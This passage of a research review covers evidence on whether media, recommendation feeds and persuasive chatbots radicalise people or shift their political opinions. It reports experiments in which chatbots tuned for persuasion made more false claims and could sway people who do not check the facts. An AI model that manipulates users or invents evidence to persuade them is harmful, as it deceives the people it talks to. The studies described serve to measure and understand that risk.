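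Most of the offences in these studies are far smaller than a massacre. Myanmar is the main case in which social media accompanied violence on a catastrophic scale. Rio recounts in *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* that attacks by Rohingya insurgents in 2016 and 2017 led to army "clearance operations" that drove nearly a million Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. By then, Facebook was almost synonymous with the internet in Myanmar. Phones came with the app installed, and shop clerks would set up accounts for a small fee.

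The state also took part in the online campaign. According to the news site Coda Story, the information ministry and the army's psychological warfare directorate tried to deflect criticism of atrocities against the Rohingya by flooding social media with pictures of dead Hindus and saying that Rohingya insurgents had massacred them. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and called for an independent examination of how far the posts had led to violence.

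One attempt at this, *When Facebook Is the Internet* (2024), uses mobile phone coverage as a stand-in for access to Facebook. It finds no link across Myanmar as a whole between access and the likelihood or intensity of ethnic conflict. During the Rohingya crisis, however, access was associated with a slightly higher probability of conflict, though the evidence is only suggestive. An earlier version (2021) reported that access had reduced conflict on average, so the result seems sensitive to how the analysis is done. Coverage is also a poor measure of use, for much the same reason as in Rwanda. Rio reports that in 2014 many people were using Facebook on friends' or relatives' phones.

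The order of events also limits how much of the violence Facebook can explain. Tensions in Rakhine State, where most Rohingya lived, escalated in 2012, and deadly clashes between Buddhists and Muslims followed elsewhere in 2013 and 2014. At that point Facebook had only hundreds of thousands of users in a country of about 50 million people. The army also had helicopters and a chain of command, so it could burn villages without Facebook. Online hatred may have mattered more by making the public tolerate or applaud what soldiers did, an effect that data on the location of fighting would not show.

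Britain had a much smaller outbreak in 2024. On 29 July a teenager murdered three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Posts quickly spread the false claim that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. He was born in Cardiff. Over the following week crowds rioted in towns across England and in Belfast, attacking mosques, police officers and hotels that housed asylum seekers. Both the murders and the false claims came before the riots, so we can't tell from the order of events alone how many people would have rioted if they had heard only the truth.

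In Rotherham, rioters tried to set fire to a hotel with people inside, so the violence could easily have killed people. But the government opposed the riots from the start. Police made more than a thousand arrests, courts jailed rioters within days, and the disorder ended within about a week with no one killed. In terms of threshold models, each early prison sentence raised the number of rioters a cautious person would want to see before joining.

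### The conditions that came before mass killing

In both Rwanda and Myanmar, there was already an armed conflict and widespread fear or hatred of the target group. Straus attributes the speed of the Rwandan genocide mainly to the civil war after the president's assassination, a state that could mobilise people in every locality, and a long history of sorting citizens by ethnicity. Militias set up roadblocks, handed out weapons and planned massacres.

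The victims had little protection, but Yanagizawa-Drott found that RTLM had less effect on individual violence where Tutsis made up a larger share of the population, perhaps because attacking them seemed riskier. Education also seems to have limited the station's influence. Where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher, the effect of full reception was roughly half as large. Literate people could read newspapers that did not share the extremists' line, though communes with more schooling may also have differed in other ways.

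A Rwandan who heard that the state would not punish killing or looting, and would treat anyone who refused to take part as a traitor, had a reason to join in even if he didn't believe the propaganda that called Tutsi cockroaches. The broadcasts could give this official permission because people knew the new government backed them. Some of the perpetrators Straus interviewed said the broadcasts were meant for the authorities. Local leaders could learn from them who was winning in the capital and what the winners wanted.

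Chatbots and fake accounts cannot by themselves guarantee that the police won't intervene, or provide people to staff roadblocks. If the historical cases are a guide, AI propaganda is most likely to contribute to mass killing when a government or an armed movement uses it against a group it already intends to attack. Losing self-government may require less than mass killing does. In Germany, a broadcaster that had favoured democracy became a tool of the dictatorship within weeks, simply because the new chancellor gained control of it.

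### The cases that nobody studies

Researchers study Rwanda because a genocide happened there. Few people write about a hate station that broadcasts for years in a country that stays at peace, because there are no massacres to map. So a feature that every known catastrophe shares, such as hateful broadcasting, may be just as common in places that had no mass violence. Straus notes that even within Rwanda, one commune under government control, Giti, had no genocidal violence.

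Comparing villages within one country solves part of this problem because it includes places with poor reception or little violence. This can show what a station added once a genocide was under way, but researchers need to compare countries to estimate how likely such a station is to start one. The political scientist Barbara Harff, cited by Yanagizawa-Drott, found that a conflict is significantly more likely to turn into political mass killing when the ruling elite makes persecution of a group its official ideology. Her finding supports the point about official permission, using cases that did not end in mass killing as well as those that did.

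A similar bias affects which messages get studied, since a list of media that preceded massacres would leave out broadcasts that reduced violence. *The Reach of Radio* uses the same kind of variation in terrain to examine broadcasts that urged fighters to desert the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa. Where the signal reached, more fighters deserted and fewer people died, although the rebels looted more to survive.

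Harff's 2003 study covers nearly fifty genocides and political mass killings since 1945. That is too few to estimate precisely how much any one medium raises the risk, and all of them happened before social media were widely used.

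## Studies of online communities, recruits and recommendation feeds

Prison staff know more about how individuals came to accept violence, because they interview convicted extremists and write detailed reports on them. This can't be learned by comparing villages or cities. Other researchers study ordinary users of YouTube, X and Facebook to test whether recommendation feeds move them towards extremes.

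### Case files of convicted extremists

*The Internet and radicalisation pathways* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2022) examined reports on 490 people convicted of extremist offences in England and Wales. The reports cover nearly everyone whom psychologists or probation officers assessed between October 2010 and December 2021, and about four in five of them had agreed to an interview. The analysis concentrates on 437 people who held extremist views before they entered prison and whose route into extremism was clear enough to classify. Of these, 108 had radicalised mainly online, 125 mainly offline, and 204 through both.

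The internet played some part in 8% of cases among people sentenced before 2007, 43% in 2010–12, 79% in 2013–15 and 92% in 2019–21. The mixed route was the most common from 2013 to 2018, but the mainly online route overtook it in 2019–21. The finding for 2019–21 is based on only 64 people. Kenyon and colleagues suggest that pandemic lockdowns may have contributed, but courts sentenced only 11 of the 64 in or after October 2020, roughly the earliest that someone who radicalised in lockdown could have reached a verdict.

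Some of the increase must reflect people spending more time online, since the average for British adults rose from about 12 hours a week in 2007 to more than 28 in April 2020. The classification method may also have enlarged the online group. People were placed in it if their report described online contact with extremists and mentioned no offline contact, so a mixed case could be counted as online if the report left out the offline contact. Some terrorist offences also happen online by nature. The most common offence in the online group was spreading terrorist material or encouraging terrorism, so if police pursue more of these cases, the online share will rise even if people radicalise in the same way as before.

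The three groups differed most in what they had done. "Attackers" here include people whom police stopped while they were still preparing.

| | Mainly online | Mixed | Mainly offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 16% | 32% | 51% |
| Offended only online | 57% | 22% | 6% |
| No offline link to other extremists | 85% | 9% | 6% |
| Strong signs of a mental health condition, neurodivergence or personality disorder | 42% | 13% | 7% |
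| Completed the attack (attackers only) | 18% | 22% | 58% |

Staff also rated the online group as the least committed to its cause and the least willing and able to use violence. Many in this group held extreme views but did no more than post about them, which is consistent with McCauley and Moskalenko's two-pyramids model.

Some of these contrasts are weaker than they look. The online group was isolated almost by definition, because anyone with offline contact would have been put in another group. Completed attacks are also hard to compare, because more than a quarter of the offline plots involved vandalism or unarmed assault, which are much easier to carry out than a bombing. None of the 17 attackers in the online group planned vandalism or unarmed assault, and about two-thirds of them planned to use a home-made bomb. The files also leave out attackers who died during their attacks, who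 may include some of the deadliest.

*Terrorism and the internet* (Binder and Kenyon, 2022) reviews a study that avoids this last problem by starting from records of attacks. The study covers 439 jihadist attackers in eight Western countries between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 54% had radicalised mostly offline and 18% online, and the offline group was three times as likely as the online group to complete an attack. Online radicalisation played no role in any attack that killed more than five people or injured more than 20. But about 2% of the attackers had radicalised online without any social contact, and they completed their attacks 2.5 times as often as the offline group. That figure is unreliable because it rests on only about nine people, but they are the nearest equivalent in these data to someone radicalised by a chatbot alone. The study also excludes far-right attackers, such as the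 gunman who announced his plans on the forum 8chan in 2019 and then killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand.

Kenyon (2023), in *The Internet and Radicalisation Pathways*, took the shift online as a possible sign that the threat of serious harm from terrorist offenders in England and Wales was starting to diminish. Binder and Kenyon had earlier given reasons to doubt such a conclusion. Online offenders may be at an earlier stage than the others, and the propaganda they spread may move someone else to violence, but neither would show up in an offender's own file.

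### Exposure to radical material

The files leave out people who saw radical material and stayed peaceful, so they cannot show whether seeing it raises the risk of violence. *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?* (Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd, 2022) combined 53 studies that allow some comparison of this kind. Four were experiments, and the other 49 measured people's media use alongside their support for political violence or their involvement in it.

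In the experiments, a single exposure to material that should in theory radicalise people raised their support for violence by an estimated 0.08 standard deviations (95% interval −0.03 to 0.19), so the true effect may be zero. Among people with aggressive personalities, the estimate was 0.13, and the interval only just excluded zero.

The observational studies found a stronger link. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship, the correlation with radical attitudes was 0.01 for watching television and 0.24 for passive exposure to radical content online. About 6% of the variation in attitudes therefore goes along with this online exposure (0.24 squared).

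The review offers little evidence that the link is much stronger among people who post radical content or discuss it with others than among those who only view it.

| Exposure to radical content online | Correlation with radical attitudes | Correlation with radical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Active | 0.22 | 0.28 |

The intervals around these figures overlap heavily, so the small gap for behaviour could be due to chance. The kind of material people look for may matter more. Binder and Kenyon cite correlations from the same review of up to 0.29 for reading jihadist magazines and 0.16 for watching beheading videos. The second may be lower because many people watch the videos out of a general taste for violence.

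These findings do not establish that the content changed anyone. People who already support violence have good reason to look for material that agrees with them, and most of the studies measured exposure and attitudes at the same time, so their results cannot establish which came first. Young men with little self-control may also be more likely both to find such material and to approve of violence. Wolfowicz and colleagues rate the evidence as low in quality, but note that the correlations with behaviour are large compared with those for other known risk factors, which is a good reason for better studies. Their searches stopped in August 2020, before chatbots were widely used.

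### How communities hold and harden their members

A forum can give people things like friends, an audience and a reputation to protect, which a video cannot. Kruglanski's "shared reality" develops partly through language. Binder and Kenyon describe a study of 110 self-declared supporters of Islamic State on Twitter, whose vocabulary and style grew closer to the group's over time. Those who conformed more also did more to mobilise others.

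On incel forums, men who call themselves involuntary celibates share a deeply misogynistic ideology and a large private vocabulary. The "blackpill" is the belief that looks decide a man's fate and that effort is useless. Members call anyone who disagrees "bluepilled", or deluded, which gives them a ready answer to outsiders. Some users praise Elliot Rodger, who murdered six people in California in 2014, as a hero. Wolfowicz and colleagues note that well-known incel attackers have often been very active posters. But the forums have many thousands of members, and very few of them have attacked anyone.

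QAnon began in October 2017, when an anonymous poster calling himself Q claimed to have secret knowledge of a coming purge of child-abusing elites. Followers won respect by decoding his cryptic posts, and when predicted arrests did not happen, they could treat the failure as another puzzle. A person who has spent months helping to build a theory has more to lose by dropping it than someone who has only read about it.

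Members of 764, a network that a Texan teenager started in 2021, win respect through cruelty. They befriend children on gaming and chat platforms, then blackmail them into sexual acts and self-harm. American prosecutors say members collect the resulting images in "lorebooks", which they trade for status and use to recruit. The FBI classes such groups as nihilistic violent extremism, because their members want to damage society without having much of a political programme. Members of 764 seem to be motivated mainly by status, much as Matza's delinquents were, whereas most theories of radicalisation include an ideology that justifies the violence.

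Moving to a private channel cuts members off from people who would disagree. Extremist groups commonly find interested users on mainstream sites and then direct them to encrypted apps. In the English and Welsh files, 65 people had used Telegram, and encrypted apps appear mostly from 2013–15 onwards, when Twitter and other platforms were starting to close extremist accounts. But Binder and Kenyon point out that secrecy severely limits recruitment, because strangers cannot join a group they cannot find. A community that hardens its members' views in private may therefore produce a few dangerous people while staying too small for mass violence.

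Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who stayed and posted. Someone who reads an incel forum for a week, finds it ridiculous and quits leaves almost no data for researchers to study, so it is hard to say how often such communities harden the views of people who find them.

### Recommendations on YouTube

Platforms can also lead people to extreme communities by accident. A recommendation algorithm is software that predicts what each user will watch or click on and puts that first. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued that YouTube's algorithm kept offering viewers something more extreme than what they had just watched, and so was radicalising people on an enormous scale. This is true only if the algorithm leads people to more extreme videos than they would have chosen themselves, and those videos then change their opinions.

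Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tested the first step. They had the browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022, and picked 125 viewing histories, most of them heavy in far-right videos. For each history they set up four automated accounts, or bots, which all watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the top suggestion. Hosseinmardi and colleagues defined the user's own preference as

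preference = partisanship of the real user's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

Under all three rules, real people watched more partisan videos than they would have by following the recommendations, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The recommended videos did not become more extreme as the session went on. When a bot with a far-right history switched to moderate news, far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, though they lasted longer on the homepage.

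This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube pushed unwilling viewers to the far right in those years. It is weaker evidence about how viewers' tastes first formed, because a real person's history already includes earlier clicks on recommendations. The bots also chose videos by rule, whereas a person may pick the most extreme of twenty suggestions. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, after heavy criticism, so nobody can now run the same test on the version Tufekci described.

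Another team ran 100,000 automated YouTube accounts and concluded that the algorithm directed right-wing users to ideologically extreme content, although the increase from one video to the next was small. This finding and the earlier one can both be right, since recommendations can lean to the right and still lean less than the videos that right-wing viewers choose. Annie Chen and others used browser software to record what a national sample of Americans watched. They found that few people watched extremist channels, and that those who did tended to subscribe to them already and to hold more hostile attitudes towards women. Like the research with bots, this study does not show how the viewers first found the channels.

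Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested the second step, whether the videos people watch change what they believe. They built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four suggestions. Some participants got two suggestions that agreed with the video they had just watched and two that disagreed, while others got three that agreed and one that disagreed.

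The slanted suggestions changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Most effects on attitudes were too small to distinguish from zero, and the two exceptions were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiments could reliably have detected effects of 0.02 to 0.04. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues gave people no choice of video and showed some of them a sequence of increasingly extreme ones, again with minimal effect.

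However, the difference between the two sets of suggestions was modest. Among people who already held firm views, the slanted version raised the share of like-minded videos they chose by 6 to 12 percentage points, which is at most half a video over four choices. Moderates who started with a liberal video ended up with noticeably different opinions from those who started with a conservative one, so the content itself had some influence.

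### The feeds of X and Facebook

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, and a feed that an algorithm selected. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active American users to spend about seven weeks on one of the two feeds, assigned at random. They did this without X's cooperation, and 4,965 users completed the final survey.

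The main result is that, among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions compared with those who kept it. Their agreement with Republican policy priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, was 4.7 percentage points higher (42.5% against 37.8%). They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The intervals are wide, and the one for policy priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points. The algorithm did not change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

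The algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed did. It also showed 3% more liberal posts and about 20% more conservative posts.

The other 3,759 participants had started on the algorithmic feed, and switching it off had no significant effect on their opinions. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. Some of those new to it began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. The researchers found that the chronological feeds of these new users would now contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

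The same explanation may account for the result of an experiment during the 2020 American election, when academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political posts, but their attitudes and their hostility to the other party did not detectably change. The experiment measured the effect of removing the algorithm from people who had already chosen friends, pages and accounts partly from what it showed them. That effect may be close to zero even if introducing the algorithm had once changed their views. The result therefore does not rule out a larger political effect of feed algorithms, although many commentators took it as evidence that the effect is small.

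That account is plausible but unproven. No one has repeated the X experiment on Facebook, which has a different owner and different users. On X, the people who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the contrast, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might explain some of it. The contrast is also less clear on some questions. For the Trump investigations, both sets of figures would fit an effect of two or three points that reverses when the algorithm is turned off. The evidence about the accounts people followed comes from even smaller groups, because the study examined the accounts of fewer than half the participants.

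Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether give the explanation some support, because leaving also removes the accounts they follow. Paying people to deactivate Facebook in 2018 reduced their political polarisation. A similar experiment in 2020 seemed to lower support for Trump, though the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

A shift of about five points in policy priorities matters in a close election, but it is very different from coming to accept violence. None of these feed experiments measured acceptance of violence.

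### Years of exposure and the people most at risk

Liu and colleagues' participants watched videos for 23 minutes on average, and Gauthier and colleagues' spent seven weeks on their assigned feed, whereas a teenager may use the same platform every day for years. Small effects could add up over that time, fade or level off. The X results give one reason to expect some accumulation, because each new account a person follows changes what they see afterwards. The YouTube results suggest less accumulation, at least for viewers who change their habits, because the sidebar recommendations quickly stopped reflecting a far-right viewing history.

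Average effects also reveal little about small minorities of users. Suppose, for illustration, that a feed led one user in 10,000 to accept political violence. The X experiment's 4,965 participants would include about 0.5 such users on average, and no survey of that size would detect the effect. Among YouTube's 250 million American users, there would be 25,000. The null results are therefore much stronger evidence against mass radicalisation than against the radicalisation of a small minority.

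That minority is hard to find even with very large samples. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had a panel of 87,988 people but obtained only 17 viewing histories in the heaviest far-right category. Ethical concerns also limit the experiments. Liu and colleagues considered testing white nationalist and pro-Islamic State videos but decided that the risk to participants was too serious, so they used videos about guns and wages.

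## Experiments on whether conversational AI changes political opinions

A chatbot writes its own arguments and can answer a user's objections, whereas a recommendation feed can only choose among things other people have made. Chatbots are also easier to study, because researchers can put a chat window in an online survey without a platform's cooperation.

### How the experiments work

In most of these experiments, participants rate their political opinions before and after a conversation with a chatbot, and some are randomly assigned to a control group. The chatbot argues for a position set in its instructions, and the participants, who take online surveys for money, type replies for up to ten turns. In some studies the control group also talks to a chatbot, but about something non-political, so that chatting alone cannot explain a difference between the groups.

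In simplified form, the analysis fits an equation like this one:

after = a + b × before + c × persuaded

Here "persuaded" is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for the control group, so c is the effect in points. Including the first rating makes the estimate of c more precise, because people's starting opinions predict much of their final opinions. The first rating also lets researchers look separately at people who initially disagreed.

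Random assignment can establish that conversations changed people's opinions, but not which part of the conversations changed them. As *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out, it identifies the effect of being assigned to a conversation. Two people may receive the same opening message, but they reply differently, and from then on they are reading different texts.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

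Hackenburg and colleagues published the largest of these studies in *Science* in December 2025. It covered 19 language models, 707 political issues and more than 91,000 persuasive conversations. The paper originally reported 76,977 British participants. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that talking with an AI changed people's opinions more than reading a message it had written. A 200-word argument by GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, a larger model, the written argument moved opinion by 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. Argyle and colleagues (2025) had found no clear advantage for interaction over a single generic message, but Hackenburg and colleagues had a far larger sample and could detect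 smaller differences.

Larger models were more persuasive on average, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. How developers refined a model after its initial training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points, more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

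The team's own post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. Nearly all of this gain came from using a second model to pick the most promising reply at each turn. Training a chatbot to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had no detectable effect. Picking replies this way raised persuasiveness much less for commercial models than for open-weight ones (0.6 points compared with 2.3), perhaps because a commercial model's draft replies are very similar.

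Besides the fact-heavy prompt, which produced the 27% gain, the team tested prompts based on well-known persuasion techniques. Two that campaigners think highly of did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. One was moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values. The other was deep canvassing, which means drawing out the listener's experiences and listening without judging. These techniques may still work when people use them, since a listener may not believe that a chatbot cares.

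Public worry about personalisation grew after reports that Cambridge Analytica had used personal data to target voters in 2016. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using such data. They put each person's opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age and party, and gave the same details to the model that picked replies. No method added more than one point, and the average gain was under half a point.

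Other research on personalisation is mixed. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic details about its partner. It also cites large studies in which tailoring added little to a strong generic prompt. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that the findings may conflict because studies use personalisation in different ways. Every chatbot also adapts to what the person types, so these experiments measure only what extra information adds. They do not measure what a chatbot could do with months of someone's private conversations.

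The most persuasive settings also made the chatbots less accurate. Across the study, an automated fact-checker, which the researchers tested against professionals, rated 81% of claims as more accurate than not. When the newer GPT-4o had the prompt about facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims was 62%, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of these settings rather than a cause of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. David Rand, a senior author, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more facts eventually runs out of accurate ones.

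Combining the most effective model, prompt, training and personal data would move opinion by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

### Candidates in real elections

Opinions about rail fares or planning rules may be easy to change because few people hold them strongly. Hause Lin and colleagues tested a harder case in a *Nature* paper published the same day, which Vargiu and Nai (2025) review in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. In the months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

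Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and most of the movement came from people who had favoured the other side. In *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, an account from Rand's university, Cornell, Waldron (2026) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters moved 1.5 points towards Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* instead reports that the Harris voters moved more, by almost four points, compared with 2.3 for the Trump voters. Both accounts describe a small effect, and few people changed how they planned to vote.

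The effect was much larger in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points in experiments that recruited 1,530 and 2,118 people before the 2025 national elections. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came in an experiment with about 500 people on a proposal to legalise psychedelics in Massachusetts. A plausible reason is that almost every American already had a firm view of Trump, while many people in Massachusetts had barely thought about psychedelics.

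If that is right, chatbots have the most influence where opinions are weakest. That influence could decide a referendum on an unfamiliar question, but it is less worrying as a cause of violence, which usually involves groups that people already have strong feelings about.

### Chatbots against campaign advertisements

Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. Comparing that figure with a chatbot's effect in another study is risky because the participants and questions differ. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with political advertising in the same experiment. In two surveys with 19,145 people, they tested seven commercial models on two American policies, a $15 minimum wage and in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants.

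In the first survey, in August 2025, some people watched a 30- to 60-second campaign video in favour of the tuition policy and others talked with a chatbot that supported it. The video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3. A technical fault left the minimum-wage video blank, so the researchers used an estimate from their 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the samples. For that issue, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for the video.

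The earlier study had found no clear difference between chatbots and videos, so newer models seem to be more persuasive. But the chatbots in this comparison also had more room to argue, writing 614 words in a typical conversation, about four times what a speaker can say in a one-minute advertisement. A campaign can also show an advertisement to people who don't want to discuss tuition fees.

Models from different companies varied in persuasiveness. In the second survey, in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved opinion on the minimum wage by 16.7 points and xAI's Grok 4 by 10.7, with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 in between. Chatbots were also more effective when they argued for the liberal side of each issue. This may reflect who they were talking to, because the researchers always had the chatbot argue against the participant's existing view.

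In their first survey, Chen and colleagues used the same fact-heavy prompt as the *Science* study, but they found no overall advantage for it in either survey. In November the prompt seemed to help Claude and Grok a little, but it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. So a prompt that makes one model more persuasive may make another less so.

### Chatbots against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg and several of the same researchers, compares the persuasiveness of AI with that of people who had good reason to try hard. In the first three of its four experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policies with either a human or an AI, without being told which. The AI models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and were prompted to rely on information.

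The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey-takers to world champion debaters. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the best tenth. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

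| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey-takers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers estimated how persuasive each person was in the contests with laypeople and debaters, and no one's estimate was above the AI's average, so the AI's lead was not due to a few weak opponents. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group the human came from.

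Forty-three of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts and achieved the best human result, 9.7 points. But the improvement was too small to rule out chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

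The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI without these limits produced 294 words almost instantly. With the limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). These debaters were some of the best in the world, so an AI that can write only short posts may still be far more persuasive than most people.

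In the fourth experiment, participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. More people gave something after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

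This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, though giving away part of an unexpected pound is easy. The canvassers also had to type, while canvassing normally happens face to face. In all four experiments, the humans could not paste prepared text, and they could not start writing until the other person had replied. A real campaigner with a file of prepared answers might close some of the gap.

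### Is it the number of claims?

Both teams led by Hackenburg attribute the AI's advantage to the amount of information it delivers. In the contest with experts, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed-down version about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far each group moved opinion. After adjustment for the number of claims, there was no detectable difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

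Participants' ratings fit this account. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of having learned something and of having heard strong arguments by about 12 points each, and of feeling understood by about 7. In the *Science* study, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot became much less persuasive when they stopped it from using facts.

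But slowing the AI down also made its messages shorter and later, and gave people more time to think of objections, so the tie alone does not show that the number of claims made the difference. The 89% figure comes from comparing groups that also differed in many other ways.

The most direct counter-evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who had another model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion strategies and compared the ratings with how far each person's opinion moved. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with persuasion. Calls to action, such as urging someone to contact a representative, had the strongest association. This doesn't prove that calls to action persuade people, because a chatbot may suggest them only once the person has started to agree. Similarly, citing evidence could persuade people more than the result suggests, because a chatbot may cite more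 of it to people who resist.

*Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, separates the possibilities better. It found that removing facts weakened a chatbot's effect, but halving the length of its messages, which cut its claims from about 26 to 18, had no detectable effect. This suggests that a chatbot needs some facts to persuade people, but that extra ones soon add little. The two results may be compatible. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, as the analysis of the expert contest assumes, a cut from 26 to 18 should reduce persuasion by only about a third as much as a cut from 37 to 12. That would be about 1.5 points, which an experiment with 1,290 people divided among several conditions could easily fail to detect.

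If the account is broadly right, newer models may become more persuasive simply by making more claims. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the *Science* study's prompt with a more recent model and counted 2.9 times as many claims per message. The newer model is the most obvious reason for the increase, although the two studies differed in other ways.

It is also unclear why making many claims would persuade people. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to contain the one argument that convinces a particular listener. People may also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. In that last case the chatbot would be exploiting a mental shortcut, which counts as manipulation even if every claim is true.

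Listeners were poor at telling true claims from false ones. In the expert contest, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt the persuader had made things up. Someone promoting an extreme cause with few facts behind it could therefore let a chatbot invent evidence, at least if listeners don't check.

### How long the change lasts

In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, about a third did. Researchers surveyed 2,782 of the expert contest's participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, a result consistent with no effect. When people from the charity experiment received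 another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

A remaining effect of two points from one fourteen-minute chat is still remarkable, and makes it unlikely that people were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But it is far less than the lasting commitment that an extremist movement needs. Repeated conversations might maintain or increase the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

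### What the experiments leave out

The participants were all paid, so the figures apply only to people who are already engaged. Rand himself thinks it is hard to get people to engage with a political chatbot.

All these results also come from typed conversations. Speech might help an AI by making it seem warmer, but the AI would lose much of its speed advantage, because nobody can listen to 300 words in a few seconds. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) had 616 British participants talk aloud with GPT-4o but didn't instruct the model to persuade them, so it tests the influence of an opinionated chatbot more than the influence of one trying to persuade.

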